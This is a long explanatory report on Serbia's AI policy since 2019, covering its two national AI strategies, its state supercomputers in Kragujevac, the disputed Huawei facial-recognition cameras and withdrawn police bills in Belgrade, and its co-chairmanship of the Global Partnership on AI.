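# Serbia's AI policy since 2019: national strategies, Huawei cameras, the GPAI chairmanship and the draft AI law

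## The two national AI strategies and what was built under them

Serbia's government adopted its first artificial intelligence (AI) strategy in 2019. The strategy set goals, measures and deadlines but placed no duties on companies or citizens. A second strategy followed in January 2025. Between the two, the state founded an AI research institute, began buying supercomputers and joined the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental body that it later chaired. Over the same years, the interior ministry installed Huawei cameras in Belgrade that were capable of facial recognition. The government promised an AI law for the end of 2026, but the law is still unfinished.

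Serbia is a candidate for European Union membership. Candidates align their laws with the EU's as they negotiate, but EU law does not bind them until they join. The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets rules for AI according to risk, therefore has no direct force in Serbia, though Serbian officials take it into account when drafting AI policy.

Serbia's alignment with the EU is further along in data protection. Serbia has had a data protection law since 2009, and the current one, from 2018, follows the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers public bodies as well as companies, and it requires a written analysis of necessity, risks and safeguards before any high-risk processing of personal data. The Commissioner for Information of Public Importance and Personal Data Protection, an independent authority, enforces it. Chambers' legal guide *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*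 (2025) reports that a working group first met in mid-January 2025 to draft amendments on matters the law leaves out, including cookies, video surveillance and AI.

### The strategy for 2020–2025

The Government of Serbia's *Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Republic of Serbia* took about three months to write. A working group formed in October 2019 at the initiative of the Prime Minister's Office. It brought together officials from five ministries, academics from four universities, AI companies, the Serbian Chamber of Commerce and the World Bank. Neither the Commissioner nor the interior ministry was represented. The public debate on the draft ran from 28 November to 18 December and drew twelve letters, and the government adopted the strategy before the end of the year.

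The case for a strategy was mostly economic. The strategy compared AI with the steam engine and electricity, technologies that spread into every industry, and noted that Serbia's exports of information technology services had grown by more than 20% for the fifth year running. It also listed risks to personal data and existing jobs, and risks from bias that systems inherit from their training data and from systems whose workings nobody can inspect.

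The Government of Serbia also argued that the country could lead its region. About 30 countries had AI strategies by then, and the government wrote that none of them was in Southeast Europe. The dates of the neighbours' documents support this claim. Bulgaria's government adopted its AI concept in 2020, Slovenia's its national programme in 2021 and Romania's its strategy in 2024. Malta published a strategy a little before Serbia, in October 2019, but few definitions of Southeast Europe include it. Being first to publish is a modest lead, and it does not measure research, companies or public services. The strategy's own starting figures in these areas were low, with about four AI startups and one AI project in the public sector.

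The strategy has five goals, which concern education, research, the economy, public services and ethics, with 22 measures under them. Some measures are broad wishes, such as more open universities. Others are specific enough to check:

- an AI institute, with the state budget as its main source of money
- a National AI Platform, meaning a shared supercomputer with software for machine learning
- an AI Council to coordinate the work and advise the government
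- at least two more "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies may test products under supervision without first obtaining a licence
- national ethics guidelines by the end of 2022

For applications the government chose four priority fields: health, agriculture and forestry, transport, and smart cities.

Responsibility for the 22 measures is concentrated in two bodies. The Ministry of Education, Science and Technological Development is among those responsible for 14, and the Office for IT and eGovernment, which runs the state's data centres, for ten. The Commissioner shares one measure, on personal data, with the Ministry of Justice and the IT office. That measure provides for a certification scheme for AI products, with 50 systems to be certified by the end of 2025. The interior ministry, which had the most intrusive AI equipment in the country, was not responsible for any measure in the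 plan for AI's "ethical and safe application", even though the drafters' own example of a discriminatory system was one that scores people's risk of committing a crime.

Funding is the least detailed part of the strategy. Its only target in euros is to raise research funding for AI institutes and projects from €2.4 million to €5 million by the end of 2022 and €6 million by the end of 2025. Three-year action plans were to supply the detail, with the first due within 90 days.

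### The strategy for 2025–2030

The government adopted the second strategy on 10 January 2025, almost a year before the final targets of the first fell due. In a statement carried by the news agency Tanjug (*Serbian gov't adopts 2025-2030 AI development strategy*, 2025), it called the strategy an umbrella document and a foundation for further AI laws and plans. The Western Balkans Info Hub's *Serbia Adopts Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* lists its main aims: stronger legislation, wider AI education, investment in research, and more data and computing infrastructure. Jelena Begović, the minister responsible for science, named healthcare, energy, public administration and agriculture as the sectors to benefit. The government also sees EXPO 2027, the specialised world exhibition in Belgrade, as a place to show the results.

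| Area | 2020–2025 | 2025–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Review of existing law by end of 2022; AI in the anti-discrimination law by end of 2025 | Stronger legislation, with the strategy as the basis for further laws |
| Skills | AI in two primary school subjects; 1,000 people a year through training by 2025 | Wider AI education and skills |
| Research | From 150 to 230 papers a year; a new institute with 50 researchers | More investment in research and innovation |
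| Computing | A National AI Platform with 100 access sites | Expansion of data and computing infrastructure, including the platform |
| Public sector | 20 AI projects and 1,000 open datasets by 2025 | AI in healthcare, energy, public administration and agriculture |
| Budget | Research funds from €2.4 million to €6 million | Programmes of the Science Fund and the Innovation Fund |
| Deadlines | End of 2022 and end of 2025 | 2030, with applications on show at EXPO 2027 |

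The second strategy keeps largely the same direction as the first but gives legislation more prominence. In 2019 the government planned to review existing law for gaps; by 2025 it wanted new law, including one on AI itself. The first strategy aimed to set up computing resources, and the second aims to expand them. Ethics was a separate goal in 2019 but is not among the second strategy's headline aims in the Info Hub's summary, although Serbia had ethics guidelines by then.

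### What the first strategy achieved

The clearest results are the institute, the supercomputing platform and the AI Council, which the government consulted on the second strategy. The ethics guidelines came in 2023, a little after their deadline. Legal change was slower. When the second strategy appeared, the group that was to add AI provisions to the data protection law was just starting work.

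The first strategy is hard to grade, partly because of its design. The Government of Serbia defined overall success as the percentage of all targets met, with 100% as the aim. But it left the starting values and targets for 11 indicators, including the number of master's and doctoral programmes in AI, to be set during implementation. Other targets depended on outside organisations. For instance, digital skills were to reach 5.4 out of 7 in the World Economic Forum's *Global Competitiveness Report* for 2024, but the Forum stopped ranking countries in that series after 2019. Reporting began with the education ministry, which updated the Council twice a year on the progress of measures that were mostly its own.

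Economic figures do not show the strategy's effect either. Miloš Vučević, then prime minister, said in March 2025 that the information and communications sector exported more than €4 billion a year and employed over 115,000 people, as the Government of Serbia reported after his visit to the data centre in Kragujevac. Those figures cover the whole sector, which was already growing fast before 2019 and most of which would exist without any AI policy. The first strategy acknowledged that Serbia had no data on what AI contributed to the economy. It called for official statistics, with at least four indicators monitored regularly by the end of 2025. Without such a series, nobody can separate the strategy's effect from growth that began before it.

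### The institute in Novi Sad

The Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research and Development of Serbia opened in 2021 in Novi Sad, the country's second city. The first strategy set ambitious targets for a new institute. By the end of 2025 it was to employ 50 researchers, supervise 30 master's and doctoral theses, start ten multidisciplinary projects and run ten more with companies. The state would provide most of the money, and business and international organisations would contribute the rest. The institute was also meant to keep up ties with Serbian researchers abroad, a sensible aim because small countries lose many of their best people in this field.

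Besides doing research, the institute was to monitor the state of AI in Serbia and help shape public policy, with the protection of human rights as an explicit purpose. It also shared responsibility for the ethics guidelines. These roles are in tension, because an institute that is funded mainly by the state and seeks joint projects with ministries and companies is awkwardly placed to criticise how they use AI.

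In May 2026 the institute helped launch SAIFA as one of its partners. SAIFA is the Serbian "antenna" of the EU's AI Factories and Serbia's main link with European AI computing. The Factories are supercomputing centres that the EU equips for AI, and an antenna connects researchers and companies in another country to them. The University of Belgrade's School of Electrical Engineering, which is older than the institute, coordinates the project. The other partners include the Institute of Physics in Belgrade, the Mihajlo Pupin Institute and the University of Kragujevac's Faculty of Science (School of Electrical Engineering, University of Belgrade, 2026).

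Work on the Serbian language also began as a task for the institute. Large AI companies train their models mostly on English and a few other big languages. Serbian offers them a small market for a fair amount of effort, since it has some millions of speakers, two alphabets and many word endings. Under the first strategy, the institute was to help the public sector and companies adapt AI to Serbian. The strategy was written before chatbots based on large language models reached the public, and it did not call for a national model. It listed language and culture among the fields that might deserve research money even without an immediate economic return.

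A national language model needs a large body of good Serbian text, which means access to data that public bodies and publishers hold, and a computer powerful enough to train a model on it. The 2019 measures dealt with these needs separately, and Serbia has made more visible progress on the computer. The purchase of its third state supercomputer includes software from Mistral AI, the French developer of language models, so the state could adapt an existing model to Serbian instead of training one from scratch. That would cost far less, but the "national" model would then depend on a foreign company's work.

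### The supercomputers in Kragujevac

The National AI Platform is in the State Data Centre in Kragujevac, an industrial city in central Serbia. The data centre opened in 2020, and the platform followed in December 2021. Bogdan Stešević, the platform's manager, told CorD Magazine that the Office for IT and eGovernment bought the equipment and runs it.

The first machine consists of four Nvidia DGX A100 systems with 32 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning, and 150 terabytes of storage. The Office for IT and eGovernment's *National Platform for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists its speed as 5 petaflops, or 5 million billion operations a second. Nvidia advertises the same figure for a single DGX A100, so the office is either using a stricter measure or counting only one of the four systems. The machine was small by international standards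 even when it was new, but it was still far more computing power than a Serbian doctoral student or a startup without its own GPUs could have rented.

Use is free for universities, scientific institutes and domestic startups in the country's science and technology parks. At the launch, the Government of Serbia also promised access to state bodies and local authorities. By October 2026, scientists, universities and technology companies were using two machines free of charge, according to *Data centar u Kragujevcu sprema prostor za novi superkompjuter* (2026), a report by the public broadcaster RTS. The IT office gives growing demand as a reason for expansion. The first strategy's indicator is a poor measure of how intensively people use the machines, because it counts the places from which users can log in, whether or not anyone uses them. Its target was 100 by the end of 2025. A better measure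 would be the hours of GPU time each group of users takes up and what they produce with it.

Vučević said on his visit in March 2025 that the security services also use a section of the data centre. This does not show that they run anything on the AI platform housed there.

The second supercomputer, an Nvidia machine, started work on 30 April 2026. At the ceremony, the US chargé d'affaires, Alexander Titolo, presented it as a sign of a new era in relations between the US and Serbia (Tanjug, 2026). In a May 2025 presentation, Stešević (2025) put its price at €5 million and its speed for AI work at 32 petaflops, with GPUs seven times faster than the existing ones. He planned to launch it in the second half of 2025, so it was at least four months late.

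The third is a much bigger purchase, at €36 million, funded with a loan from the French government. The supplier is Eviden, part of the French group Atos. The machine has 640 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper superchips, each of which combines a processor and a GPU in one unit, and 2.5 petabytes of storage. It draws 550 kilowatts, compared with 72 for the second machine. Once it is in place, the office intends to connect all three computers into one cluster.

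The new computer's power is hard to state exactly. Stešević's slides list its AI performance as 22.5 petaflops, which is less than the second machine's and cannot be right if both figures use the same scale. Manufacturers quote far higher speeds for the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks need than for the high-precision arithmetic of physics simulations, and 22.5 looks like a high-precision figure mislabeled as AI performance. B92's *Dvadeset puta moćniji od sadašnjeg* describes the new computer in its headline as "twenty times more powerful than the present one". Twenty is also the ratio of the new computer's 640 chips to the first machine's 32. If the figure comes from that ratio, it understates the gain, because the new chips are also much faster.

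At the end of October 2026 the third machine had not yet arrived from France, and the data centre was preparing a room with water cooling for it, according to *U Kragujevac stiže superkompjuter sa 640 Nvidia čipova* (2026). Three days later Mihailo Jovanović, the director of the IT office, told Euronews Serbia that he expected it to arrive by the end of the year (*Srbija želi da uđe u trku za dizajniranje čipova*, 2026). Even if it does, a water-cooled machine of this size needs installation and testing before anyone can use it, and the second machine was delayed by months despite a far simpler set-up.

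The state plans to expand the data centre further. In June 2026 the magazine PC Press reported in *Data centri u središtu pažnje* that people were comparing the centre's electricity use after the expansion with that of a town the size of Požarevac. Such a town uses far more than the third supercomputer's 550 kilowatts, so the comparison suggests an expansion on a much larger scale.

Officials' figures for investment in Kragujevac cover different things. At the platform's launch, the government put the investment in the data centre at 30 million, presumably euros. On the day the second supercomputer started, President Aleksandar Vučić spoke of €100 million invested, according to B92's *Vučić* (2026). The same ceremony opened two new modules of the building and a set of solar panels, which may account for part of the difference. The building also houses ordinary government systems and space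 for commercial clients, so neither figure measures spending on AI. The two newer supercomputers are priced at €41 million in total, but at the end of October 2026 only the €5 million machine was in service. Serbia has committed to spending the other €36 million, which is borrowed.

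## Huawei cameras in Belgrade and the withdrawn police laws

Safe City is Huawei's package of networked cameras and video-analysis software for police. In 2017, two years before Serbia's first AI strategy, the interior ministry agreed to install it in Belgrade.

### How the ministry bought the system

The US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported in 2022 that Serbian officials became interested in Huawei after China's quick arrest of a hit-and-run suspect impressed them. In the summer of 2014, a driver killed a young man, Luka Jovanović, on Branko's Bridge in Belgrade and fled the country. Serbian police took a month to trace the driver to China. Chinese police arrested him within three days of receiving photographs from Serbia, with the help of surveillance technology that included facial recognition. The police already had a suspect and a photograph in that case, whereas the later dispute in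 Serbia was mostly about people whom the police do not suspect of anything.

The most detailed account of the next steps is a case study from Huawei's website, which became widely known through *Huawei knows everything about cameras in Belgrade* (2019) by SHARE Foundation, a digital rights organisation in Belgrade. Huawei first tested nine cameras at five places, including the ministry's headquarters, a police station and a sports arena. It reported that the test had successfully covered facial recognition, number plate recognition and behaviour analysis. After the two sides signed a strategic partnership agreement in 2017, Huawei installed 100 high-definition cameras at more than 60 sites and remodelled the police command and data centre. The aim was to cover all of Belgrade and eventually the whole country.

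Officials presented the project to the public only in early 2019. Nebojša Stefanović, then interior minister, and Vladimir Rebić, the police director, announced 1,000 cameras at 800 locations over the next two years. Stefanović said police would know which street and which car a suspect had come from, and who had sat in the car before. RFE/RL reported that Huawei had published its case study five months earlier.

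SHARE asked the ministry for the contract and the documents behind it. SHARE Foundation's *Living under the watchful eye* describes the replies, which contradicted what officials had said in public. Rebić had told the state broadcaster that police chose the 800 sites after a broad analysis of crime in Belgrade. The ministry answered that no document contained such an analysis or a list of the locations. It classed everything about the procurement as confidential, and the price is still unknown.

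SHARE published its article about Huawei's case study on 29 March 2019. Huawei had taken the page down by 9:30 the next morning, but SHARE had saved a copy. Andrej Petrovski, SHARE's director of technology, later told RFE/RL that the removal showed how politically sensitive the project was for the government. The copy is good evidence of what Huawei installed but weaker evidence of results, because Huawei wrote it to sell the product and included little evidence that outsiders could check to support its claim that the cameras had helped solve many crimes.

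### How the system recognises a face

Somebody has to watch the footage from an ordinary surveillance camera, whereas facial recognition software searches each frame for faces automatically. It converts each face into a template, a list of numbers calculated so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. To compare two faces, the software measures the distance between their templates and reports a match if it is below a set threshold. Raising the threshold finds more of the people police are looking for but also produces more false matches.

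The ministry described its own planned version in a working draft of a data protection impact assessment, which accompanied two police bills in December 2022. According to SHARE Foundation's *What are the provisions of new policing draft laws*, the software would detect faces during recording and extract biometric data from the captured photo. The ministry would keep photos with biometric features for 72 hours. Police could search them in two ways:

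- An "automated" search would run live. The ministry would restrict it to certain locations or certain people through "security profiles".
- A "semi-automated" search would run afterwards. Police could take an unknown face from the system and look for it in the ministry's other databases, or take a person they had already identified and reconstruct that person's movements.

For someone at a demonstration, the later search matters at least as much as the live search, which gets most of the attention. Police can decide whom to identify at any point within the storage period, even if they suspected no one during the demonstration.

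How many people the software can identify depends on which database it searches. Milan Marinović, the Commissioner, told RFE/RL that the police hold one database of missing people and criminals and another of ordinary people, built from identity cards and passports. With the second, the software can identify almost any adult in the street, not only people on a list. Marinović wanted the law to keep the two databases separate and limit access to the second, and said the ministry's proposals had not done so.

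The other technical difficulty is errors. Suppose that 100,000 people pass the cameras in a day and police are looking for ten of them. Software that finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags one passer-by in 1,000 will produce nine correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so more than 90% of its alerts will be wrong. This helps explain a 2018 finding by the British group Big Brother Watch, quoted by SHARE, that 95% of UK police matches had wrongly picked out innocent people. The software has improved a great deal since then, which reduces false alerts, but the system still takes a template from every passer-by.

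### The dispute over the impact assessments

When SHARE first asked in 2019 for the impact assessment that the data protection law requires, the ministry replied that the requirement did not yet apply. This was correct. Parliament had adopted the law in November 2018, but it took effect only on 21 August 2019. The post of Commissioner, who heads the supervisory authority, had also been vacant since Rodoljub Šabić's term ended in December 2018, and parliament had not appointed a successor by the middle of 2019. The ministry announced the cameras during this vacancy, before the assessment duty took effect.

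The ministry wrote an assessment once the law applied. Statewatch's *Serbia* reports that SHARE, Partners Serbia and the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy analysed it and concluded that it met neither the formal conditions for its contents nor the material conditions for the quality of its reasoning. The Commissioner also found in November 2019 that the assessment did not comply with the law.

The interior ministry also lacked a law that allowed the processing, so a better assessment would not have been enough. The justice ministry had argued that video surveillance needed its own law and should be left out of the data protection law, but it had not proposed such a law by mid-2019. In 2022 Marinović said that facial recognition would remain illegal in Serbia until a proper legal framework existed, and that he would not approve any law that failed to protect ordinary citizens' data. Petrovski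 described the interior ministry's approach as buying the equipment first and trying to legalise it later.

### The "Thousands of Cameras" campaign and the camera counts

SHARE leads *Hiljade kamera* ("Thousands of Cameras"), the campaign against the system. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Europe’s civil society resistance against mass surveillance* describes the campaign as a community of individuals and organisations whose website went live in May 2020. Ana Martinović, a human rights lawyer at SHARE, said in the European AI Fund's *Interview with Ana Martinović from the SHARE foundation* that the work began in 2019 and has never stopped.

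The campaign began with information requests, and even the refusals helped by exposing contradictions in the official account. When the ministry would not disclose the cameras' locations, SHARE asked residents to photograph cameras and upload the pictures with coordinates. In its legal case, SHARE argues that no law permits the police to conduct biometric surveillance of public places, that the ministry has never shown that watching everyone is necessary or proportionate, and that Serbia has a record of officials abusing their powers without consequences. The last argument is the hardest to answer by redrafting a bill, and Petrovski said in 2022 that he did not think any safeguard could prevent abuse.

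The volunteers' map is one of several counts, which differ partly because they measure different things.

| Cameras | What the number counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | First phase in Belgrade, at more than 60 sites | Huawei's case study, in SHARE Foundation |
| 1,000 | Cameras announced in 2019 for 800 locations in Belgrade | Interior ministry, in SHARE Foundation |
| About 2,000 | Cameras mapped by volunteers across Serbia by 2022, most of them in Belgrade | RFE/RL |
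| About 8,100 | The larger planned system, usually rounded to 8,000 | Interior ministry's later plans |

The largest figure, about 8,000 cameras, is the least clear because sources use it for different things. RFE/RL wrote in 2022 that the authorities had bought 8,000 cameras. Biometric Update's *Serbian data protection authority criticizes alleged facial recognition forensics plan* reported that more than 8,000 Huawei cameras were planned for Belgrade. The publication's later article *Serbia’s surveillance systems are rising amid a democratic deficit*, which covered a report by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN), gave 8,000 as the size Serbia's camera network had reached. The numbers of cameras bought, planned and installed are unlikely to be the same. The ministry's definition of the system also includes mobile cameras, so the figure of 8,100 may include cameras that are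 not mounted on poles.

BIRN put the number of cameras Huawei had installed in Belgrade at 1,000, the number announced in 2019. The volunteers' map may miss cameras that are hard to see and may include some that belong to other systems. Photographs of the cameras also cannot show whether anyone runs facial recognition on their images.

### The 2021 and 2022 draft laws

The ministry first tried to create a legal basis with the draft Law on Internal Affairs of 2021, a general police law with biometric provisions. It would have let police run a nationwide network that captured and processed faces in real time. The public debate lasted three weeks. SHARE Foundation's *Total surveillance law proposed in Serbia* objected that the ministry had not shown why it needed to treat every resident as a potential criminal, and that nobody had assessed the effects on journalists, activists and vulnerable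 groups. It demanded a moratorium.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, wrote to the government that the provisions were incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which has bound Serbia since it ratified the Convention in 2004. *Personal Data Processing by the Police in Serbia* (Pisarić, 2026) treats the case law of the European Court of Human Rights as relevant to how Serbia interprets its constitutional right to data protection. Under the Convention, an interference with private life must have a basis in law and be necessary in a democratic society. The draft would have provided the basis in law, so EDRi's objection concerned necessity.

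SHARE also warned that Serbia would become the first European country with permanent, indiscriminate surveillance of public places. That claim is accurate only if Europe excludes Russia, because Moscow had switched on city-wide facial recognition in 2020. A permanent national system would still have been new among EU members and candidates.

The interior minister withdrew the draft in September 2021, within weeks of its publication. SHARE Foundation welcomed the decision in *Draft withdrawal a step towards moratorium on biometric surveillance*. The ministry began informal consultations that included the Commissioner's office and SHARE, but did not adopt a moratorium.

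The second draft came out in December 2022 (SHARE Foundation, *Biometrics again in the Draft Law on Internal Affairs*, 2022). Article 44 defined the surveillance system as a set of fixed and mobile cameras with analytical software, parts of which would process biometric data. A companion bill on data processing contained the 72-hour limit and, according to Biometric Update's *Serbian rights group warns of implications in biometric surveillance act*, required the ministry to store the face images separately from the video.

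The ministry had also allowed officers to identify people with the software only when looking for the perpetrator or a missing victim of an offence that the state prosecutes on its own initiative. This restriction is loose, because most crimes in Serbia fall into that category, including many minor ones.

SHARE's main objection was that these limits applied too late. The system would extract biometric data from everyone who walked past and only afterwards restrict whom the police could search for. The extraction would also need no court order, although Serbian criminal procedure requires one for the most intrusive ways of collecting evidence. The ministry argued that police need the technology to track criminals and terrorists. The Professional Association of the Police supported the bill, warned against politicising it and pointed out that EU countries had long been debating facial recognition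 too. Whether the restrictions were enough depends largely on whether extracting and storing a biometric template is already an intrusion, or becomes one only when an officer runs a search. Under data protection law in Serbia and the EU, collection and storage both count as processing, which supports SHARE's position.

The government withdrew the second draft on 26 December 2022, after two sessions of public discussion, and promised broad consultations. According to SHARE Foundation's *Round two of the battle against mass biometric surveillance*, experts and the public had contested several provisions on the powers of the police and the minister. Biometrics was therefore only part of the reason for the withdrawal. The earlier drafts also provided for rubber bullets, and Bojan Elek of the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy said the second draft would give Serbia a police force tailored to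 the ruling party.

### The third draft, from April 2026

A third version followed, partly because of EU money. Serbia had promised a new police law in its Reform Agenda, a list of reforms on which payments from the EU's Growth Plan depend. According to the National Convention on the European Union's *Joint Comments on the Draft Law on Internal Affairs* (2026), the ministry formed a working group of its own staff in November 2024 and gave it until the end of January 2025, but published the draft only in April 2026. The Convention, a platform of civil society groups that follow the accession talks, had refused an invitation to consultations in August 2025 because it saw no point in discussing a new law while police were violating the existing one every day.

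This time the ministry left out the most disputed biometric provisions. The Belgrade Centre for Security Policy's *Komentar na Nacrt zakona o obradi podataka o ličnosti* (2026), a submission on the new data-processing bill, praised the ministry for removing them. Article 57 of the main bill, on surveillance in public places, would allow police to film and photograph people, recognise number plates and detect offences. It does not mention facial recognition.

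The article still gives the police broad powers. The Belgrade Centre for Security Policy (2026) objected that it would require police to keep recordings for at least 30 days, whereas data protection law calls for a maximum period. Police could also use the camera systems of other public bodies and of companies. BIRN's report cited an RFE/RL finding that 42 local governments had bought cameras, some with facial recognition, so this clause could give police access to many cameras outside Huawei's network. The draft provides no legal basis for searching stored footage for faces, but the footage would be available to search if a later law provided one.

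It is unclear whether the draft has become law. On 10 July 2026, parliament adopted a weapons law from the same April package. Tanjug (2026) did not mention the police law in its short report of that session, but it named only four of the 18 agenda items. In August, the interior ministry presented bills on other subjects, including the DNA register, to the parliamentary committee responsible for the police (National Assembly of Serbia, *30th Sitting of the Defence and Internal Affairs Committee*, 2026).

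### Whether police use facial recognition

The ministry says that it needs the cameras to fight crime and manage traffic, and that facial recognition is not in use. Belgrade does use cameras for traffic enforcement. In August 2026 a new system of 30 cameras there began recording offences such as speeding and using a phone at the wheel, according to 021.rs' *Ako vozite kroz Beograd, da znate* (2026).

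RFE/RL reported in 2022 that police had not activated facial recognition on the cameras. That year BIRN found procurement requests showing that the ministry was trying to buy facial recognition software from Griffeye, a Swedish company whose products Europol uses. BIRN did not confirm a sale. The requests suggest that the ministry did not get everything it wanted from Huawei, and they show that it was pursuing facial recognition while it had no legal basis for using it.

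According to Huawei, however, facial recognition worked in the tests before 2017, and after the first phase police could use the company's technology to find suspects in stored video. This shows that the system was capable of facial recognition, but not that police used it routinely, because they can search video by number plate or clothing without analysing faces.

The question became more urgent after November 2024, when a railway station canopy in Novi Sad collapsed, killing 16 people and setting off mass protests. A tabloid then obtained airport surveillance footage of Nikola Ristić, a protest activist. Mysterium VPN, a seller of privacy software, reported that the Commissioner could not establish who had leaked it, because three agencies had access to the airport's cameras without the required agreements. In May 2025 the Commissioner ordered the airport to sign the agreements, but by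 April 2026 it had signed only one, with the BIA, Serbia's security agency. SHARE has also confirmed that at least 14 people in Serbia, including students and opposition politicians, were targeted with advanced spyware in 2026.

Neither case involved facial recognition, so neither is evidence that police identified protesters with the Huawei system. But the airport case shows that access to surveillance footage can be poorly controlled, which makes the ministry's assurances harder to rely on. People in a crowd cannot tell whether police have searched for their faces. An independent inspection of the ministry's software and search records could provide much stronger evidence than either side has published.

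As of 2026, the ministry has not published an inventory of its cameras or said which analysis software it runs. BIRN's findings from 2024 suggest that the wider market had expanded beyond the original Huawei deal. Most of Serbia's cameras came from two other Chinese manufacturers, Dahua and Hikvision, and buyers usually bought hardware and software together. In a statement carried by Beta Briefing's *Partners-Serbia Organization*, Partners Serbia named schools, day care centres and homes for the elderly among the places with systems capable of facial recognition.

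Serbian law still does not expressly permit the police to identify people by their faces in public places. New rules could instead come through the draft data protection law of July 2026, which covers video surveillance and biometric identification, according to Mijatovic in *Serbia's draft Personal Data Protection Law*.

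## The GPAI chairmanship and the Belgrade declaration

Serbia joined GPAI in November 2022, a few weeks before the interior ministry published its second police bill. The partnership brings governments and experts together to promote responsible AI. Serbia hosted the partnership's ministers in Belgrade in December 2024 and shared the chair with Slovakia in 2025.

### What GPAI is and what its chair can do

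GPAI began as a Canadian and French plan for an international panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel. The United States stayed out at first. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), it joined in 2020 partly to influence the new body and partly to build a coalition to isolate China. Serbia joined later and was an unlikely member of such a coalition, since its police had bought their cameras from Huawei.

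GPAI has no power over its members' laws. Under its *Terms of Reference* (2022), membership created no legally binding rights or obligations. Members were to apply the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, and leave it to others to write new norms. The terms provided one sanction, expulsion by a two-thirds vote of ministers, after a review of whether the member was acting in line with the shared values. A simple majority could open that review.

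The chair mainly organised meetings and represented the members. Each year the members elected an incoming chair, which became lead chair the next year and outgoing chair the year after. The incoming chair proposed themes for the experts' work. The lead chair hosted the annual summit, spoke publicly for the members under their guidance, and ran the Council, where ministers met once a year. Most contested decisions needed a two-thirds majority, so the lead chair could not settle them alone.

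By 2023 GPAI was in difficulty. Brookings gives three reasons. Research centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw almost all the substantive work, so other members had little influence. Funding was unreliable. Experts who had expected to recommend policy found that governments wanted only practical tools from them. Members also failed to agree on a new arrangement for the OECD-hosted secretariat before the old one ran out. In July 2024 they merged GPAI with the OECD's work on AI policy and kept the GPAI name.

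The merger enlarged GPAI from 28 countries and the EU to 44 countries and the EU. Serbia is one of six countries in the merged body that were not OECD members, so it gained from the rule that all members take part on an equal footing. The concept note for the merger (GPAI, 2024) changed the chair's job. The chair or co-chairs now lead the Council, a working-level Plenary that meets at least twice a year, and a Steering Group that prepares proposals but makes no decisions. The chair can steer a text, but any member can block it because decisions require consensus. The chair is also expected to pay for the ministers' meeting, and in return gets visibility and some influence over the agenda.

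### How Serbia joined and when it held the chair

Ministers welcomed Serbia as a GPAI member in Tokyo on 22 November 2022, together with Argentina, Senegal and Türkiye. The Government of Serbia's *Serbia becomes member of Global Partnership for Artificial Intelligence* lists the criteria for admission as progress in developing AI and a commitment to developing it responsibly. Ana Brnabić, then prime minister, called the decision a great recognition for Serbia. The government also described Serbia as the first member from its region, which is true of the Western Balkans but not of a region that includes Slovenia, a founding member.

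Accounts of the chairmanship differ because the merger changed the rules partway through Serbia's term. Members had elected Serbia under the old rotation. Telegraf's *Vucic announced excellent news* reports that President Vučić said Serbia would chair GPAI for three years and called this "magnificent news for Serbia". That overstated the role even under the old rules, since Serbia would have led only in the second year. The new rules have no incoming or outgoing chairs.

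| Year | Serbia's role under the old rotation | Serbia's role in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Incoming chair, supporting India | Incoming chair; ran the ministers' meeting in December |
| 2025 | Lead chair | Co-chair with Slovakia |
| 2026 | Outgoing chair, supporting the next lead chair | Ordinary member |

Most of the confusion concerns the end of 2024. Under the transitional arrangements, India and Slovakia co-chaired the Plenary for the rest of the year, while Serbia was to chair the Council meeting in the last quarter. Serbia therefore chaired the ministers' meeting in Belgrade a few weeks before its own one-year term began. Tanjug's *Begovic* (2024) reported that Serbia had already taken over the GPAI chair from India. But Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, called Serbia the "incoming co-Chair" in his opening speech, published in the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial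 Intelligence Summit* (2024).

In the Belgrade declaration, ministers at the summit named Serbia and Slovakia as co-chairs, and further down they listed India as lead chair for 2024 and Serbia as co-chair for 2025. The Government of Serbia's summit page, *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2024), still describes Serbia as lead chair in 2025, a title that the merger had replaced. Vučević, then prime minister, said more accurately at the opening that Serbia would take over the chairmanship together with Slovakia.

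### The Belgrade summit

The summit took place at the Palace of Serbia on 3 and 4 December 2024. Serbian officials counted more than 1,000 participants. NICT's *Report on Participation in the GPAI Serbia Summit 2024* (2024), from the Japanese research institute that runs GPAI's Tokyo centre, put the number at over 1,200. Badža's *Deepening global recognition* (2025) gave more than 1,500, but also misdated the summit to 2023. The Japanese figure is probably the most reliable, since NICT took part but had no stake in the host's success.

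The minutes of the ministers' meeting (GPAI, 2024) list heads of delegation from 36 of the 44 member countries, five of them online. Begović, the science minister, told reporters that all 45 countries at the meeting had agreed to the declaration. His figure matches the full membership, counting the EU as a country, better than it matches the attendance list. Business, trade unions and the technical community also had representatives there. Civil society was also entitled to take part as an observer, but its advisory body is not on the list.

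In his speech, Cormann set out four priorities for the merged partnership: helping countries carry out national AI policies, measuring their AI capacity, strengthening AI safety and reducing AI's environmental impact. For safety, he proposed a common framework for reporting AI incidents. He named privacy among the risks but did not mention police use of AI.

The public programme mixed policy discussion with promotion of Serbia. According to the OECD's *2024 GPAI Summit Serbia* (2024), the second day included sessions on the risks of AI and on transparency and accountability in the public sector's use of data. The organisers scheduled presentations of EXPO 2027 and of Serbia's biotechnology project, the Bio4 Campus, between these sessions. In his opening speech, Vučević recalled the 2019 strategy and promised its successor by the end of the year, a deadline the government missed by ten days.

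Begović chaired the ministers' meeting on 4 December, which lasted two and a half hours. Officials had negotiated the declaration beforehand, so little remained to settle. One member had asked to remove the word "we" from the start of each sentence, and Begović accepted this as a matter of grammar. Another delegation recorded in writing how it understood the word "gender".

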